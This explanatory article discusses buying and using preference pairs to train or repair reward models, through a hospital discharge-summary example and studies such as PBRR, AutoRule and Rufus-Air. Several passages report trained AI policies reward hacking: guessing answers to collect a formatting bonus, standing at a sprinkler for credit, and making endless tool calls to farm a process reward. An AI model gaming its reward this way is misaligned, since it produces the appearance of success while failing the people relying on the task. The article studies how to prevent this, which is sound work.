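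Voting fails when most judges overlook the same mistake. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students and AI researchers look for factual errors in chatbot answers to medical questions. They then sent 834 suspicious passages to medical experts and professional fact-checkers, who confirmed errors in most of them. When a first reader and a medical expert disagreed about one of these passages, the reader had nearly always seen no error. A majority vote would have overruled many of the readers who were right.

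Some disagreement remained after the second round. Two medical experts agreed on 81 per cent of the passages they both saw, but this was hardly better than chance because they marked nearly all of them as wrong. For discharge summaries, it may help to require anyone who reports an error to point to the line in the patient's record that contradicts the summary, so that a colleague can check the evidence instead of adding another opinion.

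### How many pairs are enough

Gao and colleagues observed a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, which would cost the hospital $30,000 at $15 each. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons. The team noted that this contradicted other results inside OpenAI and might be specific to their set-up, so 2,000 is a rough guide for a first purchase and not a general minimum.

Aouad and colleagues asked how much more pairs can help beyond that. In their model, every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of all answers suitable. A high p means that prompts overlap, so that comparisons collected for one are useful for another. The designer buys M comparisons, chosen without knowing the rewards or the next prompt, and trains a policy whose KL divergence from the starting policy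 is at most K. The average gain in true reward over the starting policy is then at most

σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The minimum appears because the proof gives two separate limits, and the gain must respect both.

The limit involving K follows from a general inequality. For any quantity f, its average under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the starting policy. Let f be t times the amount by which an answer's true reward exceeds the average, for some positive number t. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so its rewards follow the normal distribution and the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

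gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit involving M comes from counting the answers that the labels cover. M comparisons include at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of them suit a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer they don't cover yields only average quality. A policy can at best pick the top answer from about 2pM candidates, and the expected maximum of N normal values is at most σ√(2 log N) above their average. The extra 1 in the formula allows for falling back on an average answer.

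Neither argument requires the labels to be correct, so the limit also holds for noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues also come close to the limit by picking about √(2M) answers and comparing each with every other. When both budgets are large, the gain from these comparisons is smaller than the limit by a factor of at most about √2, so the formula is accurate to within roughly that factor.

The table shows the limit from the data alone, assuming that K is large enough not to matter.

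| Pairs | Cost at $15 each | Highest possible gain, p = 1 | Highest possible gain, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $15,000 | 3.90σ | 2.47σ |
| 10,000 | $150,000 | 4.45σ | 3.26σ |
| 100,000 | $1,500,000 | 4.94σ | 3.90σ |

Going from 1,000 to 100,000 pairs raises the ceiling by about 27 per cent if p is 1 and by about 58 per cent if p is 0.01. Extra data helps more when prompts have little in common, but the returns shrink quickly in both cases. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 pairs costs $1.35 million and raises the ceiling by 11 per cent if p is 1 and by 20 per cent if p is 0.01.

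The formula also suggests how far to optimise. With 10,000 pairs, the two limits meet at a KL divergence of 9.9 if p is 1 and 5.3 if p is 0.01. Moving the policy past that point cannot raise the ceiling and increases the risk of over-optimisation.

### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They took 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users, had a 4-billion-parameter language model write 600 answers to each, and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs.

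They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For every proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. They repeated this with a second method, which reweights the same answers to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty. The table gives R², the share of the variation in these peaks that each type of curve explains.

| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
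|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Error-free | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Error-free | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

For the noisy tests, the team drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, which reversed 33.6 per cent of the labels. They were noisier than the physicians' labels in Lyu and colleagues' data, and the same pattern of shrinking returns appeared.

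The results clearly rule out gains proportional to M or √M, but they distinguish less well between √(log M) and log M. With error-free labels, the predicted √(log M) curve fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. For the smallest proxy, the two curves fitted about equally well, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. Because each curve had two adjustable constants, the experiment supports the shape of the formula but not the particular gains in the table above.

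The formula has other limits. All the labels came from a model, and nobody trained a policy, since both methods only select among answers already written. The theory treats answers as unrelated, while a real reward model applies what it learns from one answer to similar ones. The experiment also grew the dataset by adding prompts with 300 pairs each, so the smallest set covered only two prompts. A hospital would more likely collect one or two pairs per patient, and might learn more from its first 600 pairs.

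Whether to spend money on new pairs or repeat labels is also an open question. At 10,000 pairs, the cost of two more labels per pair would instead buy 20,000 new pairs, which would raise the theoretical ceiling by 5 to 10 per cent. Aouad and colleagues did not test repeat labels. A reasonable course is to label a few hundred pairs several times and measure the disagreement before deciding.

### Choosing pairs and getting more from each

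A label is most informative when the judge is equally likely to prefer either output. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that a label gives about the difference in scores is P(1 − P), where P is the chance that the judge prefers the first output. This is 0.25 when P is 50 per cent and only about 0.01 when P is 99 per cent. Asking doctors about pairs with an obvious winner therefore wastes most of their time, unless the reward model is wrong about which output wins.

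*Active selection* uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which pairs the experts see. Aouad and colleagues' ceiling does not cover this method, because it assumes that the designer chooses all pairs in advance. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, 530 actively chosen human labels cost $44, compared with $316 for the full set of 3,800. Hate-speech labels are categories rather than preferences, so the same reduction may not work for pairs.

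A reward model may be unsure about a pair because it has seen too few similar pairs or because experts themselves are divided, and more labels help much less in the second case. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is a better guide to which pairs to label than a single model's uncertainty, since it tends to fall once there is enough data. Christiano and colleagues chose their video clips this way, but in some tasks the results were worse than with clips chosen at random.

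Another approach is to collect more from each reading. The annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* also marked the passages they liked and disliked, which took only 9 per cent longer than choosing the better answer. Each disliked passage produced another pair, so one reading yielded about ten pairs instead of one. These pairs are less informative than ten independent ones because they all come from the same two answers, but unlike an ordinary pair, they record which passage the annotator disliked.

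### Reusing a public reward model

The cheapest option is to buy no labels and use a public reward model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters for the last stage of training a chatbot at Amazon. The chatbot's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares chatbot answers, rose from 83 to 89 per cent on hard prompts and from 39 to 53 per cent on creative writing.

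The reward model worked well only on some prompts. When the team trained on the varied prompts from *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse. The team also rejected prompts with complex instructions or tool use because the reward model could not score them reliably. They ultimately used simpler prompts from an older dataset, added a length penalty, and ran this stage last to leave less time for reward hacking.

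Malik and colleagues found that reward models detect factual errors more easily when a language model was prompted to make them than when they arise naturally. A hospital that tests a public reward model by planting mistakes in good summaries may therefore overestimate how well it detects real ones. The hospital should test it on real mistakes from the model it is training.

Public reward models make non-expert labels less valuable. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that existing models outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the best annotations improve them further. A designer with a small budget should probably start from a public model and spend the money on expert labels rather than on a large set of labels from the general public.

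### AI labelers

Language models can also label new pairs. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human-labelled and synthetic pairs at equal cost. They priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30, based on crowdworkers' pay, and a pair written and labelled by language models at one or two cents. They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. An AI judge then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers.

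For general helpfulness, a few hundred dollars' worth of AI data brought most of the possible improvement. More data added little, and one model's win rate fell from 88 to 79 per cent at $1,000. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, and overtook the best AI result for two of the three models. For summaries, human data never caught up with AI data. Combining the two did not help. Llama's summaries won 72 per cent of comparisons with AI data, 59 per cent with human data and 52 to 56 per cent with mixtures.

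These results favour AI data partly because of the design. The final judge was itself a language model, and the AI data differed from the human data in the answers as well as the labels. The tasks also needed no special expertise. But experts cost far more than crowdworkers. At $15 a label, the hospital would pay about 1,500 times the cost per pair of the AI data for helpfulness.

Stronger AI labelers cost more. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that labeling an example costs at most $0.0025 with a model run on the designer's own hardware and about $0.36 with a leading commercial model, which is close to the study's cost for crowdworkers. The commercial model's price is about one fortieth of the hospital's.

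The main risk is that AI labelers make systematic mistakes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* points out that GPT-4, which labeled several popular datasets, tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many labels, but a reward model learns a consistent bias as if it were a real preference. Practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reported that AI annotators made fewer errors than people, but that those errors were often harder to explain. Most regarded experts as the best source but could not afford to use them regularly.

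In Cecil and Freedman's study, GPT-5 agreed with the medical experts more often than the first human readers did, but it accepted about 25 per cent of the suspicious passages that an expert marked as wrong and missed some errors that human readers had caught. This suggests that a language model could search every summary for possible errors while doctors check what it finds and a random sample of what it passed. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports success with a similar division of work, in which people verified only a couple of per cent of the training pairs, but those pairs accounted for most of the improvement.

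### Expert-written rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good answer that a language model can apply to any number of outputs. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft a rubric for each of their 7,034 medical questions, using the physicians' preferred answer as a guide. One physician corrected the draft and another checked the corrections. Three quarters of the rubrics needed only one round of correction and checking.

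Training a 4-billion-parameter model with these rubrics raised its score on the difficult part of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 5.2 to 22.9 per cent. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so it may favour a model trained this way. The team then condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles, such as stating when a patient should seek urgent care. GPT-5.1 used the principles to write rubrics for 16,872 new questions, with no physician working on the individual questions.

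Yang and colleagues asked a language model for documents at three levels of quality, then tested whether lawyers' judgements recovered the intended order. Rubrics took the lawyers more time than comparisons and gave worse results.

| | Comparing pairs | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |
| Better document came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
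| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.91 | 0.15 |

The better and worse documents received the same score on about three quarters of the criteria. The rubrics may have left out what distinguished the documents, such as depth of analysis. Comparisons also did better than rubrics for all eight language models tested as judges.

However, the better documents were usually longer. When the team regenerated the weaker document to be longer than the better one, the results implied that about 66 per cent of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without that part, the lawyers would have picked the better document about 56 per cent of the time, close to the rubrics' figure. Some of this preference for length could be justified, since longer legal work may also be more thorough, but a reward model trained on the comparisons would learn the preference whether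 or not it was justified.

A rubric is in effect a hand-designed reward whose terms a language model scores, so it has the same problems of missing criteria and wrong weights. A summary can satisfy the item "mentions follow-up care" by listing a useless appointment. But doctors can read a rubric and correct a faulty item in minutes. As with other written rewards, starting from a rubric may also reduce the number of pairs they have to label.

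## Using preference pairs to repair a hand-built reward

A faulty hand-built reward may still be right most of the time. The hospital's formula misjudges discharge summaries that mention key terms but misstate them, yet it ranks many others sensibly. The hospital could keep the formula and use the doctors' preference pairs only to correct it, which may take fewer pairs than learning a reward from scratch.

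### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. The reward is good evidence of what they want in those situations but poor evidence of what they want elsewhere.

In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She sets the reward at +1 for a target square, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and tests the robot on maps that contain nothing else. She never considers lava, so if the robot later encounters it, its sensors produce an arbitrary score for it and the robot may drive in.

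*Inverse reward design* works backwards from Alice's reward to what she probably wanted. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward, if the true reward is R) ∝ exp(β × average R of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training),

where β measures how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward. If Alice really preferred grass to dirt, her reward would have produced poor behaviour in her tests, so that possibility is unlikely. But true values of +1, 0 and −10 for lava all fit her reward equally well, because her maps had no lava.

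The robot deals with this uncertainty by planning for the worst case. It samples many possible true rewards and scores each square by the lowest value that any of them gives it. Lava then scores −10, so the robot goes around it. In simulated maps with 5 per cent lava, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when they had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no lava detector. The method worked less well when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because it then had to work from behaviour planned on the classifier's output, which a weighted sum of the raw measurements cannot easily reproduce.

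Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that worst-case planning would also make the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can observe, and that designers' mistakes are random rather than systematic. They expected asking the designer follow-up questions to be key to progress.

A preference pair can serve as such a question. The hospital's designer probably had ordinary summaries in mind, which usually describe correctly the drugs they mention. The formula's score of 3.0 for the inaccurate summary B is therefore weak evidence that anyone wants summaries like B, and a doctor can determine whether B is preferable by comparing it with A.

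### Residual reward models

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, use the answers to learn a correction, which they add to the existing reward:

repaired reward = written reward + learned correction.

The correction is trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the sum of the written reward and the correction. The written reward is rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correction is limited to between −1 and 1. These steps keep training stable, but they also prevent the correction from cancelling an exploit that the written reward scores ten standard deviations above average.

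The starting reward can be written by hand, written as code by GPT-5, or learned from demonstrations. Cao and colleagues tested all three kinds on eight simulated robot tasks, with a program labelling the pairs according to the true reward. On the six tasks where the robot received exact positions instead of camera images, all three versions generally learned faster than PEBBLE, a standard method that learns the whole reward from pairs. In a task where the robot presses a button, adding a correction to a reward learned from demonstrations raised the success rate to 100 per cent. When they instead continued training that reward's own network on the pairs, the success rate stalled at 20 per cent, so it can be better to leave the old reward intact.

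A typical starting reward penalised the distance from the robot's hand to the object and from the object to its goal, so even without repair it led the robot to roughly the right place. In reward hacking, the written reward instead leads the policy away from the intended behaviour.

### Preference-Based Reward Repair, step by step

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill address this harder case. Their method, *Preference-Based Reward Repair* (PBRR), also adds a learned correction, g, which starts at zero. It then repeats four steps:

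1. Train a policy on the written reward plus g.
2. Collect outputs from this policy and from a fixed *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. Ask people to compare pairs that contain one output from each policy.
4. Retrain g on all the pairs collected so far.

The trained policy finds the exploits, and the reference policy provides behavior to compare them with. For the hospital, the reference policy could be the language model before reinforcement learning.

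The main novelty is the loss for training g, which has three parts:

loss = usual preference loss
+ λ₁ × average of [g(preferred)² + g(rejected)²] over pairs that the written reward ranks correctly
+ λ₂ × average of g(preferred)² over pairs that it ranks wrongly.

The λ₁ term discourages changes to outputs that the hand-built reward already ranks correctly. When the ranking is wrong, the λ₂ term penalises raising the score of the better output but does not penalise lowering the score of the worse one.

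The formula scores discharge summary A at 2.4 and summary B at 3.0, so under the Bradley-Terry model the chance that a doctor prefers A is 35 per cent. The table compares three corrections that all reverse the ranking by the same margin.

| Correction | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of preferring A | Preference loss | Average in the λ₂ part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 3.0 | 35% | 1.04 | 0 |
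| Lower B by 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 71% | 0.34 | 0 |
| Raise A by 1.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 71% | 0.34 | 2.25 |
| Raise A and lower B by 0.75 each | 3.15 | 2.25 | 71% | 0.34 | 0.56 |

The usual loss is the same for all three corrections, but PBRR's loss favours lowering B's score. This is safer for the hospital because summary A, though accurate, omits three of the ten key terms, and raising its score could teach the policy to write more summaries with the same omissions.

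A single pair still isn't enough to identify what is wrong with B, so the network might learn to penalize mentioning all ten terms. The λ₁ part of the loss helps prevent this if the data also include complete, accurate summaries that doctors prefer to incomplete ones. The formula ranks those pairs correctly, so the loss keeps g close to zero for the complete summaries, and the network must rely on some other difference between them and B.

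Preferring to lower scores rather than raise them makes sense if the written reward's errors are mostly overestimates, as they are in most known examples of reward hacking. In case they are not, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues weaken both penalties during training by setting λ₁ and λ₂ to 10 divided by the number of pairs the written reward has ranked correctly so far.

The method can still stop too early. Suppose a policy has four options, and the reference policy always chooses option 3. (The numbers are invented, but the structure follows an example in the paper.)

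| Option | Written reward | True reward, case 1 | True reward, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 (reference) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The policy first chooses option 1. The judge prefers option 3, so PBRR lowers the score of option 1 to below that of option 3, and the policy moves to option 4. The judge prefers option 4 to option 3, which matches the written reward, so PBRR makes no further changes. In case 1, this single correction leads to the best option. In case 2, the policy never tries option 2, which the written reward scores far too low. PBRR has an optional extra step for exploring such options, but it is impractical for complex tasks, and the experiments did not use it.

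### How well the repairs worked

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on three of the simulators that Pan and colleagues had used to study reward hacking, and on a small gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | Pairs per round |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health | 1,521 |
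| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | 361 |
| Gridworld | Gives credit for dry tomatoes when the robot stands at a sprinkler | 361 |

The team compared PBRR with five other methods. One used no pairs and trained on the hand-built reward with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for leaving the states that the reference policy visits. Two learned a reward from scratch, one with such a penalty and one without. The other two were residual reward models, also one with a penalty and one without. The team used the true reward to choose the best penalty for these methods but did not use it to tune PBRR.

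After two rounds of repair, PBRR clearly outperformed every other method on three tasks and was level with RLHF from scratch on traffic. By the end, it matched or beat every method on all four tasks, and it was more stable on every task except insulin dosing. Several other methods got better and worse as they received more pairs, so a designer who could not measure the true reward would not know when to stop. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

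The gridworld shows why the other methods struggled. After 1,800 pairs, RLHF from scratch had learned to reward entering any square with a tomato, because the runs in its data that visited more tomatoes were always preferred. The policy therefore stayed on one square and collected the learned reward repeatedly, although the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. With the residual reward model, the first policy went straight to the sprinkler, and all the pairs compared runs that ended there. The reward model learned to value the tomatoes along that route, and the policy never explored the rest of the map.

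Both parts of PBRR contributed to the results. When trained with the usual loss, PBRR assigned too much reward to whatever the reference policy did and scored lower on all four tasks. Residual reward models trained with PBRR's loss still scored lower than PBRR, except on the traffic task. Removing just one of the two penalties lowered scores only on the pandemic and insulin tasks.

PBRR worked about as well when the reference policy was an untrained network that behaved randomly, as long as it reached different situations from the trained policy. PBRR could also correct a written reward that was too low in some places, not just too high. When the team gave three of the nine tomatoes a negative reward, PBRR still came close to the best possible performance, but it needed more pairs.

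The repaired rewards could still be over-optimised. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the final rewards for longer than they had trained policies during the repair. Performance held steady or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually declined on the insulin task. They recommend training the final policy for only as many steps as the repair used in each round. This makes sense because the comparisons only correct exploits that a policy finds within that many steps.

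### Simulated labels and strong assumptions

A program, rather than a person, labelled all of these pairs. It added up the true reward of each run and drew the label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. The labels therefore contained random mistakes but no systematic bias, such as a preference for longer summaries. People would also find these comparisons hard, because most covered an entire run and the insulin comparisons covered stretches of up to 1,920 steps.

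Repair can also be expensive, even though it needs fewer pairs than learning from scratch. At the hospital's $15 per label, one round would cost about $5,400 with the number of pairs used for traffic and $94,000 with the number used for the pandemic. The team matched every run of one policy with every run of the other, so the 6,241 pandemic pairs came from 158 runs. A hospital could probably learn almost as much from a fraction of those pairs, but the team did not test this.

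The paper proves two kinds of guarantee. One limits the total shortfall in true reward over T rounds to an amount that grows roughly with √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the limit on the average shortfall. This limit matches an earlier result for learning from scratch, so it does not explain why repair needed fewer pairs. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the method includes the extra exploration step, which the experiments left out.

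The other guarantee is that the final policy will eventually be at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes unlimited pairs that cover everything either policy might do, with error-free labels based on regret. With such labels, the repaired reward comes to rank the two policies' runs exactly as the true reward does. The final policy is the best one under the repaired reward, so none of its runs has more regret under that reward than any run of the reference policy. Because the two rewards rank these runs the same way, this also holds under the true reward. But the guarantee means little if the reference policy behaves at random. The paper also concludes that the repaired reward is unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but only for a set that contains the reference policy and the best policies for the repaired reward. Other policies that arise during training could still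 exploit it.

### Turning pairs into written rules

Preference pairs can also supply new written terms for the reward. In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) gave 256 labelled pairs to the language model DeepSeek-R1 and had it reason about why the preferred answer in each was better. The model then extracted general rules from its reasoning and merged duplicates, which left 1 or 2 per cent of the rules. One of the remaining rules is "Validate answers against provided context and avoid unsupported extrapolation", which would suit a discharge summary well.

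During training, a smaller language model judges, yes or no, whether each answer satisfies each rule. The policy's reward is the score from an ordinary reward model plus ten times the share of rules satisfied, minus a constant and a KL penalty. Wang and Xiong trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 21.6 per cent, compared with 15.1 per cent when the same reward model was used without rules and 16.8 per cent for the best of the other baselines. Over two passes through the data, its win rate against the starting policy stayed high, while the win rates of two of the three baselines without rules declined.

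The rules account for only part of the improvement. Wang and Xiong had also instructed the checking model to accept an answer only if it was concise. When they removed this instruction and the factor of ten, the win rate fell to 14.5 per cent, slightly below the result without rules. The improvement therefore depended on a hand-written instruction and a hand-set weight.

As with expert-written rubrics, people can read and correct the rules, but a language model still checks whether an answer satisfies them. When the checking model sampled its replies at random and answered each question 100 times, it gave its more common answer only about 83 per cent of the time. A policy could learn to exploit the checking model's errors, as it can with any other learned reward.

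### Adding written limits to a learned reward

Developers also start from a learned reward and add hand-written terms to it. In the last stage of training Rufus-Air, Amazon's chatbot, Chang and colleagues lowered the score of answers that exceeded a length limit, in proportion to the excess. Earlier stages had made the answers longer without making them correspondingly more useful. The chatbot's win rates rose in this stage, but the results do not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the reward model.

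The penalty applied only to answers with a positive score. This is an odd condition for a reward model trained on pairs, because the zero point of its scores is arbitrary. On the dataset that supplied the prompts, even the preferred answers averaged −4.23. The number of long answers the penalty affected therefore depended partly on that arbitrary zero point.

An earlier stage trained the same model to search the web. Its hand-written reward included a bonus for putting the final answer in a box, and the policy learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching. Chang and colleagues removed the bonus and let an answer earn a positive reward only after at least two successful tool calls. The policy could still make two pointless calls and answer from memory, so the team checked for this.

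### A judged reward for each step of video editing

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. Their main reward scored the finished work using automatic checks, a language model's judgement or both, depending on the task. They then added a *process reward*, for which another language model judged every step. This judge was a general model with a prompt, not a reward model trained on preference pairs, but a developer who adds a learned term must also decide how much weight to give it.

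The table compares training with no process reward, with a process reward weighted at a constant 0.5, and with a weight that stayed at 0.5 for the first 20 of 50 updates and then fell to zero by update 30. In "Fine cut", the longest task, the model adds sound and transitions.

| Training | Runs cut off before finishing | Tool calls per run | Score on fine cut | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
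| None | 1.5% | 61 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Finished work only | 0.3% | 52 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| With process reward, constant weight | 44.1% | 166 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| With process reward, falling weight | 6.2% | 100 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

With a constant weight, the model learned to keep inspecting frames and calling tools, which the judge scored highly, until it ran out of time. Late in training, the process reward kept rising while the score for finished work fell. Standardisation may have made this worse, because Zhao and colleagues standardised the two rewards separately within each group of runs. When all the finished work in a group got the same score, only the process reward affected training.

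Reducing the weight of the process reward during training kept most of its benefit. Early in training, scoring each step helped the model on long tasks, where a single score at the end gives little indication of which steps were good. On the shorter tasks, the process reward added little even when its weight was reduced over time. The team chose when to reduce the weight after seeing where the constant-weight run went wrong, so a developer with a new task would probably need a trial run too.

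### Which terms to write and which to learn

Just as some tasks suit a written reward and others a learned one, some terms within a single reward are better written by hand and others learned. Designers should write a term by hand when a program can check exactly what they want or when they need a hard limit. They should use preference pairs to learn qualities that people can recognise but not define. A written term that only correlates with what designers want, such as the hospital's count of key terms, is a reasonable starting point for repair.

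A reward that is easy to check can still miss what its designers want. In the boxed-answer example, a program can detect the box without error, but the designers wanted a researched answer, and a box is only a sign that some answer exists. Even a check on the right thing may accept some wrong outputs. For automatic pass/fail checks, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives conditions under which training favours outputs that exploit errors in the check over correct outputs with the same reward. Designers should therefore inspect a sample of the outputs that pass.

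A hard limit should be a condition that no other term can outweigh. If an overlong discharge summary loses 2 points but the extra text gains 2.5 points from the reward model, the policy will still write overlong summaries. The hospital could give every overlong summary the lowest possible reward. *IR³* (2026) describes a more flexible approach for cases where some violations are tolerable. It sets a ceiling on the average amount of reward that comes from features linked to hacking, raises the penalty while the average is above the ceiling, and relaxes it when the average is below. This controls only the average, so it would not suit an error that must never happen, such as naming the wrong drug.

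The video-editing results partly fit the division. A program can check whether the model delivered a finished video, so under the rule the model would earn process reward only if it had delivered one. Zhao and colleagues did not try that. Their results also show that a judged term can be useful early in training and harmful later, which the rule does not account for.

The PBRR experiments are a weaker test than they seem. In the traffic task, the true objective was the average commute time, which the simulator can measure. A designer who noticed cars blocking the ramp could have replaced average speed with commute time in the reward, without using any preference pairs. In the insulin task, the designer could likewise have used the true reward, which was a standard formula for health risk. The political cost of a lockdown is a better example of something to learn from people, although the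 simulator also used a formula for it.

For discharge summaries, the hospital could reward only those that have a valid format and stay within a maximum length, keep the count of key terms as a starting score, and learn a correction to that score from doctors' comparisons. The correction would have to detect misstatements in medical text, which is much harder than detecting that a robot is standing at a sprinkler. None of the PBRR experiments involved a language model, so the hospital should first try the method on a few hundred pairs and check whether the correction also lowers the scores of inaccurate summaries that were not used in training.
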